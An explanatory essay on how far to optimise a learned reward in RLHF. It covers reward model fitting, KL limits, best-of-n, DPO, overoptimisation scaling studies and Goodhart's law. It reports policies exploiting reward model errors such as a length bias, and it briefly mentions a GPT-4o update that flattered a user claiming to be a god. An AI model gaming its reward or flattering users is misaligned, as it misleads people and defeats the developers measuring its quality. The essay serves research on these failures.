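# How far to optimise a learned reward: limits on policies under limited data and distribution shift

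## Policies, learned rewards and the question of how far to optimise

A learned reward is a function, fitted to data, that scores an AI system's outputs as a proxy for the quality people want. Developers use learned rewards because nobody can write down the scoring rule for much of what they ask of a language model, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. They collect human judgements, fit a function to them, and train the model to produce outputs that score well. Because the function is an estimate from a limited sample, training the model hard against it can lead the model to produce outputs that the function scores wrongly.

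The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Another part uses automatic checks instead of a learned reward where answers can be right or wrong, as in mathematics. According to Lambert, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined such checks with reward models for general preferences. Learned rewards remain the usual tool for behaviour that no check covers, such as tone and helpfulness.

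### A model that writes summaries

A policy gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains how closely a language model fits this definition. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next situation is the old text with that token added. All of these are known exactly, but the reward is missing, because a conversation has no equivalent of the rule that decides who has won a game of Go. RLHF usually treats a whole response, rather than each token, as a single action with a single score. The probability that the policy π gives to response y on prompt x is written π(y | x).

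For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted each summary y to faithfully convey its post x to someone who will read nothing else. How well it does this is the true reward, r(x, y), which cannot be measured directly.

The researchers therefore approached it through a chain of substitutes, losing something at each step. Their own judgement defined what counted as good, hired labelers made the comparisons on their behalf, and a neural network learned to predict the labelers' choices. The network's output is the learned reward, r̂(x, y). Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, which suggests that labelers matched any one researcher's judgement about as well as another researcher would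 have. It also means that roughly a quarter of the individual judgements were in dispute before any model was fitted.

The reference policy is the policy before optimisation. In the summary work, it was a model trained to imitate the summaries people wrote for their own posts. Later training started from this model, which also produced many of the summaries that labelers compared. The data are therefore most informative about the kind of text the reference policy already writes. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model had only a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

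To compare policies, let J(π) be the average true reward of the summaries that π writes, taken over many posts. The regret of a chosen policy is the shortfall from the best one available:

regret(π) = J(best available policy) − J(π)

If the best available summariser averages 2.0 and the chosen one 1.4, the regret is 0.6. A designer who rules out some of the available policies may rule out the best one. Regret will then look smaller, although the summaries are no better, unless it is still measured against the original best policy.

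### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Labelers in this work mostly did not grade summaries. They saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

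P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If summary A has a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a labeler picks A. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A's score is higher by 3.

To fit the reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

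This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both summaries changes no prediction, so a learned reward of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing how other summaries of the same post scored. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The ambiguity is harmless for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective.

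The assumption of a single hidden score is more questionable, because it treats disagreement between labelers as noise around one shared standard. That is tolerable for summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues warn that tasks on which people disagree about what is right will need much more care over whose judgement counts.

Reward models improve slowly with more data. When the same team trained them on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. If that trend continued, eight times as many comparisons would raise accuracy by a little over 3%.

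Average accuracy also hides systematic errors. The team asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate set of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model gave too much credit for length, and an optimiser can exploit that error on every post. The trained policies did write longer summaries, but the bias may not explain all of the increase, because people also like the extra coverage that length allows.

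### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Most discussions of how much to optimise use a measure of distance between the new policy and the reference policy, π₀. The common choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, taken over responses drawn from the new one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

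The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. A new policy that always gives one particular answer raises that answer's probability from 0.01 to 1, so its divergence from the reference policy is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A policy that drops half of the answers and chooses evenly among the rest has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.7 nats.

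The divergence does not depend on how good the answers are. Moving all the probability onto the worst of the 100 answers gives the same 4.6 nats as moving it onto the best. The divergence is also asymmetric. It stays finite if the new policy drops answers that the reference policy gives, but it is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an answer the reference policy never gives.

### Using the learned reward

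Reinforcement learning is the original way of putting a learned reward to work. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely, over and over. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. They did not maximise the learned reward alone. The quantity they maximised was

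average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of leaving the reference policy. They gave two reasons for the second term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which they had trained the reward model. The results were good. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time; a model about ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries managed 43%. Whatever its errors, the learned reward held a great deal of real information about quality, and a developer who declined to optimise it at all would have thrown that away.

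Best-of-n needs no further training. It draws n responses from a policy, scores them with the learned reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the original policy. A larger n selects more strongly but takes more computation, since the policy must generate n responses for every answer. The method can only return responses that the original policy could generate, and very rare ones stay fairly rare. If there are 100 equally likely answers, 16 draws include the single top-scoring answer about 15% of the time.

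Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. The idea of Rafailov and colleagues starts from the objective above, which has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards reward:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a summary that scores one point above another becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to it as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which gives some sense of how much rides on this one setting.

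The equation also runs backwards. Given a policy and the reference policy, one can solve for the reward that would make that policy the best one:

r̂(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that gap. The formula for the chance that a labeler prefers A to B then contains only the two policies' probabilities. DPO adjusts the policy until that formula fits the comparisons. Suppose again that β = 0.5 and that the new policy has made A 7.4 times as likely relative to B as the reference policy did. The implied gap in reward is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 73%, as before.

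DPO therefore still learns a reward, expressed through the policy's own probabilities, from the same finite set of comparisons. The limit on distance also remains, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it enters implicitly through the reference policy. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarisation and dialogue and was much simpler to run. Lambert, considering more recent and larger models, reports that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better in practice, but says the reason is hard to identify.

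### Should the policy maximise the estimate?

The general worry is decades older than RLHF. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage is useful but too blunt to guide training. When the summariser was optimised against its reward model, the summaries improved at first. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell while the predicted score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

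Lambert separates overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can earn high scores from the reward model even on posts it has never encountered, but those scores no longer reflect people's preferences as they did before. Lambert also calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned model of preferences never captures everything people want. This is a fair claim about what happens if optimisation keeps increasing, but it leaves open how much optimisation a particular reward model can take.

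A toy example shows why it is hard to decide how far to optimise a learned reward. Three summaries of a post have true rewards of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and the learned reward estimates them at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9. The third estimate is badly off because that summary is unlike anything the labelers compared. A policy that maximises the learned reward picks the third summary, for a regret of 1.2. A cautious policy picks the first, because it resembles what the reference policy usually writes, and has a regret of 0.4. If the third estimate were corrected, maximising would pick the second summary and have no regret, while the cautious policy would still have a regret of 0.4. Caution therefore helps only when the learned reward is wrong about outputs that the optimiser would choose, and it can be hard to tell from the data whether it is.

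There are four main ways to keep a policy from simply maximising the estimated reward. The designer can shrink the policy class, the set of policies the optimiser can choose from, to rule out many ways of exploiting errors in the estimate. A distance penalty keeps every policy available but lowers a policy's score for departing from the reference policy. Pessimism lowers the reward where data are scarce, by judging each policy on a low estimate that is still consistent with the comparisons. Finally, the optimiser can stop short of the maximum, by ending training early or by choosing at random among high-scoring responses instead of always taking the top one.

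## How true reward rises and then falls as a learned reward is optimised

How tightly any of these methods should constrain a policy depends on where the true reward stops rising. Stiennon and colleagues found that people's preference for a policy's summaries began to fall under heavy optimisation. Measuring precisely where the decline begins would take very many human judgements, because each level of optimisation produces a different policy and neighbouring policies differ only slightly.

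In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by treating the score of an existing reward model as the true reward. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward model. This one had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

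The policies were GPT-3 models already trained to imitate human answers to a broad range of instructions. The team optimised them with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n. They measured the gold score in standard deviations, with the reference policy's average set at 0.

As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it scored a muddled sentence about tornadoes highest, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, but the averages over many questions formed smooth curves.

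### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They found that a different formula suited each method:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

Here a governs the initial rise and b the decline. Both are fitted to the data, and their values differ between the two methods.

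True reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
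| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at which no gain is left | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. It falls to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, and further optimisation makes the policy worse than the reference policy. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. At 1.6 nats, a quarter of the divergence at the peak, the policy already has three-quarters of the maximum gain. Past the peak, the gain falls back to that level at about 14 nats.

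Under the reinforcement learning formula, the decline is more gradual. Whatever the values of a and b, true reward falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right at the start, because it makes the curve infinitely steep at d = 0. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

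### The prediction for 60,000 samples

It is easy to find a formula for a hump once the whole hump is visible. Best-of-n allowed a harder test, because its divergence can be calculated directly from the number of responses drawn:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this gives 6.9 − 1.0, or 5.9 nats. With n = 60,000 it gives 10.0 nats, so sixty times as many draws add only about four nats. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose it.

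The divergence formula also implies that a developer using best-of-n in the invented example would need about 1,400 draws per answer to reach the peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Computing costs would stop most developers long before 200 billion draws, whereas a reinforcement learning run can pass its peak just by running longer.

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward, although it grew roughly linearly with d. This matters because developers can watch the learned reward during training but not the gold score, and the learned reward keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

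### What moved the peak

Larger reward models helped. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, a and b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the height of the peak predictable for different sizes. In the reinforcement learning runs, a barely changed and b fell as the reward model grew, so larger models helped by weakening the decline in true reward.

Gao and colleagues linked the two numbers to different kinds of error. If the errors in the learned reward were independent of quality and normally distributed, optimisation would select partly for error, and the true reward would rise more slowly than the learned reward but never fall. The decline must therefore have another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or responses unlike those in the comparisons. The team mainly suspected the unfamiliar responses, and took the fall in b as a sign that larger reward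 models handle them better.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b didn't change in a clear pattern as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold score little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

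The size of the policy made little difference. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The gap between learned and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

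The KL penalty acted like early stopping, making the policy settle closer to the reference policy. At a given divergence, the penalised policy had about the same gold score as an unpenalised one but a higher learned reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Why KL does not compare across methods

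True reward took far more KL divergence to peak, and then to decline, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

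KL divergence does not measure quality, so much of a policy's movement away from the initial policy may have nothing to do with reward. A small change in the right place can also alter the policy's behaviour considerably while adding very few nats. KL divergence is therefore a good scale for tracking one method under fixed settings, but it is unreliable for comparing methods. For example, ten nats is extreme for best-of-n, but a PPO run might pass it early.

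When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned reward rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in learned reward to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score then reached a higher peak. Its larger KL divergence therefore did not indicate a worse result.

### Noisier labels and more data

The original experiments used OpenAI's own models and perfectly consistent labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated them with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped to mimic disagreement between labellers. Optimising against a single reward model led to overoptimisation both with and without this noise. In the noisy PPO runs, a strong enough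 KL penalty removed the decline but also significantly reduced performance.

Gao and colleagues had left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed an answer with a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the developer has M comparisons and a budget of K nats. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

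σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so even a perfect ranking of the compared responses can't gain much more than that. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a budget of K nats, and the lower of the two limits applies.

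The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Setting the budget lower wastes information in the data, while exceeding it only adds the risk of optimising errors in the learned reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth on newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, growth with √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Growth with log M fitted the smallest model's peak scores almost as well, but √(log M) was the better fit for the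 larger models. Under either fit, returns to additional data diminish quickly.

The theory explains the height of the peak better than it explains the fall. In the construction that reaches the limit, the learned reward is the best possible estimate given the data, so a policy optimised against it gets, on average, the true reward it predicts. Real reward models are not the best possible estimates. They also generalise from one response to similar ones, whereas the theory assumes that rewards are independent. In the experiments, the team used the gold scores to choose n, so the peaks are what a developer could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop. The team also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a new policy.

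### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO skips the separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same probability ratios. GPT-4, rather than a gold reward model, judged how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

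With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. When the limit on distance was loose, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO's win rate fell least, and with the largest model it fell little or not at all. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n. The rise and fall is well supported, but these data do not show which formula describes it.

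DPO can go wrong because the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, a new policy that gives each of them 50% fits the data as well as possible. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% fits equally well, however bad C is, because the loss depends on the odds of A against B, which are the same in both cases. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on one comparison in a toy problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto some sequences that were not in the data.

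The smallest language model overoptimised almost immediately. In DPO the policy also serves as the learned reward, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model. The result may therefore be another case of larger reward models being more resistant to overoptimisation, which would reconcile it with the earlier finding that policy size barely matters.

Training statistics were a poor guide to where the win rate peaked. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting the comparisons had no discernible relationship to how often the model's summaries won. Correcting for length changed the curve, but the win rate still fell at higher divergence. A developer using DPO therefore needs an outside judgement of quality to know when to stop.

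### Repeated rounds of feedback

If the reward model fails on responses it has never seen, a natural remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same in every round. The total gain is then

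k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so repeated feedback adds b·d·log k to the result. Under these assumptions, the best total gain from four rounds is four times the best gain from one. The formula therefore has no diminishing returns, which is hard to believe over many rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some value of k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and PPO optimised a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a positive score even at those distances. Slight overoptimisation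 remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

The best procedure trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy. Restarting breaks the formula's assumption that distances add up, so the flattening is not a clean test of the formula. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked worse. When Wolf and colleagues tried it, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. New comparisons can correct the reward model without undoing the damage to the policy, so a developer should keep a copy of the policy from before the decline.

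### Is a gold reward model a fair stand-in for people?

Human data show the same kind of divergence. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The second model served as a check because it was trained on separate data, but it could still share any bias that ran through the whole dataset.

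A gold reward model has the same weakness. The experiment depends on treating the gold model's score as the true reward, which removes any difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data can encourage such flattery if labelers reward support more than accuracy, and a gold model trained on the same kind of data would probably have given it a high score.

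The gold model may also be too similar to the models it tests. In the original experiments, both were versions of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real settings. If both models overrate the same responses, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to object. The reward models in those experiments also had perfectly consistent labels, an advantage that models trained on human choices lack. Both differences suggest true reward would peak earlier in real settings than the gold curve indicates.

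Gold models also produce odd scores. For the question about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses was a strained answer about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer, which most people would surely choose.

The rise and fall is well established across several methods and families of models. The position of the peak in nats depends on the method, the reward model and the judge, so a developer has to find it for each system, preferably with human judgements that were not used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their results to policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

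## Why choosing the highest estimate selects errors, and when that calls for a limit

Every learned reward contains errors, but they justify a limit on optimisation only under certain conditions. Choosing the highest score must favour options with positive errors, and those errors must change which option wins. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high, for example, still identifies the warmest room. The developer must also be unable to correct the scores first. A limit on how far to optimise is justified only if the harm also grows as the search for high scores continues. If any of these conditions fails, a limit can reduce true reward without any benefit.

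### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three summaries each have a true reward of 0, and each score has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the top-scoring summary usually has a positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It grows with the number of options. The top score is on average about 2 too high with 30 equally good options, about 2.5 with 100, and about 4.9 with a million.

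Even when the options are not equally good, the highest score is, on average, at least the true reward of the option chosen. The truly best option's score is right on average, and the highest score is never lower than that score. The highest score therefore averages at least the best option's true reward, which no choice can exceed.

This disappointment is different from regret. Someone who picks among three equally good summaries will be disappointed by 0.85 on average but will have no regret, since no other choice was better. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. The figures below come from their published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because an error in the original simulation made the disappointment look too small.

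| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, a wrong option gets the top score 27% of the time. Each mistake adds at least 1 to the regret, so regret averages at least 0.27. Even so, choosing the option with the top score is the best rule for someone who knows nothing about the options except their scores.

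### Correcting the scores before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains for general readers, is to correct each score before comparing them. The correction combines the score with a prior, which is a belief about the true reward held before seeing the score. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also normal, then

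corrected score = score / (1 + noise variance)

The result is a posterior mean, which is the expected true reward given the prior and the score. Suppose summary A scores 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.1, and summary B scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 9. A's corrected score is 1.0/1.1, or about 0.91, and B's is 2.0/10, or 0.2. A developer who chooses by raw score picks B and loses about 0.7 in expected true reward.

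If both scores had the same noise variance, the correction would shrink them by the same factor, so the developer would expect less from B but still choose it. With a common prior, therefore, plain maximisation leads to the wrong choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

A reader's comment on the essay gives an example of how this gets worse with more options. One box holds 50 gold coins and has an accurate label. Nine other boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

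Learned rewards probably have the same problem. They should be fairly accurate for responses like those the labelers compared and much less accurate for unusual ones. The usual reward model outputs a single number, so the optimiser treats an accurate score of 2.0 the same way as a badly wrong one. Training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree is one way to estimate how reliable each score is.

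The prior can be estimated instead of guessed. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which can use the whole set of options to estimate how much true rewards vary.

*AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, sets out a strong argument against any further limit once the scores have been corrected. If the beliefs behind the corrected scores are right, then whatever option the developer chooses will deliver its corrected score on average. The option with the highest corrected score therefore has the highest expected true reward. A rule that forbids this option, or chooses at random among the good ones, cannot have a higher expected true reward. Anyone arguing for a limit therefore has to identify something that the corrected scores leave out.

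### When maximising a doubtful reward is still best

Armstrong defends maximisation in cases where it looks reckless. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. Either time in the left square is valuable or time in the right square is, and the robot can't find out which. If it assigns a 51% probability to the left square being the valuable one, its best plan is to go left and stay there.

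Even with a difference of only two percentage points, the robot does better to commit to the more probable square, because dividing its time between the two wastes turns in the middle. Someone who cared only about the right square, and did not know in advance which square the robot would favour, would still want it to commit. They would get everything half the time, which is better than getting slightly less than half every time.

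Armstrong thinks people fear this kind of behaviour because the example omits something they know about their preferences. Most good things have diminishing returns, for instance. Suppose the robot has 100 turns and gives the left square a probability of 60%. If value grows in proportion to time, it should spend every turn on the left. If value grows with the square root of time, and moving costs nothing, its best plan is to spend about 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right. The robot is still maximising, and it hedges only because the reward now more accurately describes what people want.

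He lists the conditions under which maximising should be safe:

- The optimiser averages over the possible rewards, weighted by probability, instead of adopting the most probable one.
- The right reward is among the possibilities and does not get an unfairly low probability.
- All the possible rewards are on comparable scales, so that one with large numbers does not dominate.
- The rewards include any diminishing returns.

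Standard RLHF fails the first condition on this list because it fits and optimises a single reward model. Armstrong considers the condition about the right reward the hardest to ensure. Learning methods often favour simple explanations, and what people want is unlikely to be simple.

Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) extends his argument to deliberate caution. One cautious policy is to maximise an outcome's worst score across the possible rewards. Armstrong objects that this could sacrifice a great deal of one good thing for a tiny chance of improving whatever is currently worst. If a developer has a good reason for caution, such as the risk of an irreversible loss, they can include a heavy penalty for it in the possible rewards and have the optimiser maximise the average. Armstrong accepts that this fails when an important variable is missing. If the target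 includes only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will protect human happiness.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The errors discussed so far have mostly been random noise. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection to the goal, and noise accounts for only one of them.

The optimiser's curse is an example of the regressional form. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable because no proxy is exact. The harm may be slight, since the option with the highest score is still the best choice when all the scores are equally noisy.

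In the extremal form, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line that fits a curve well over a short range and badly beyond it. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change, as the relationship between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. If a reward model learns from short summaries that extra length is good, it might still reward length in a summary longer than the original post.

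The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy without improving the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing. Similarly, longer summaries tend to cover more of a post, so length correlates with quality in the comparisons, but a policy can pad its summaries without covering anything more. This can happen even at ordinary scores.

The adversarial form requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had begun breeding cobras. An agent that knows how someone will choose can also arrange beforehand for the high-scoring options to be the ones it prefers.

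Shrinking noisy scores corrects for the regressional form, but to correct for the other three, a developer has to know where the proxy stops working or who is trying to defeat it.

### Where the Bayesian correction fails

Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) because a corrected score is only as good as the beliefs behind it. For example, if the developer thinks the noise variance of summary B is 0.1 when it is really 9, B's corrected score is 1.8. The developer then picks B, although its expected true reward is still 0.2.

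Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true (realisability). Without that assumption, a learner can keep making the same mistake however much data it collects. Demski would rather ask for calibration, meaning that, for example, true reward should average 2 among all the options with a corrected score of 2. A learner can achieve this for common scores by comparing its past estimates with the results. But an optimiser selects options with extreme scores, which are rare, so the learner has few past results to compare.

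According to *AISC team report*, Goodhart's law still applies when an agent cannot compute the correct posterior mean, because the agent has to maximise an approximation, which is itself a proxy with errors. The participants hoped that this approximation would be closer to the goal than the original proxy. They did not expect adding beliefs about beliefs to help much, since the first layer of beliefs should already contain everything the agent knows.

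Averaging over several possible rewards may do little to protect the right one. Suppose the right reward has a probability of 40%, and some outcome lowers it by 100 while raising all the others by 70. The weighted average changes by −40 + 42, a gain of 2, so the optimiser accepts the outcome. Demski concludes that only a probability above one half guarantees that the right reward has any influence on the choice.

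Armstrong replied in a comment on the post that this holds only if losses are roughly proportional. If losing something essential lowered the right reward by 1,000, the average would fall by 358 and the optimiser would avoid that loss. Demski also expected the possible rewards to overlap, because they must all fit the same data. The overlap is least certain for outcomes unlike anything in the data.

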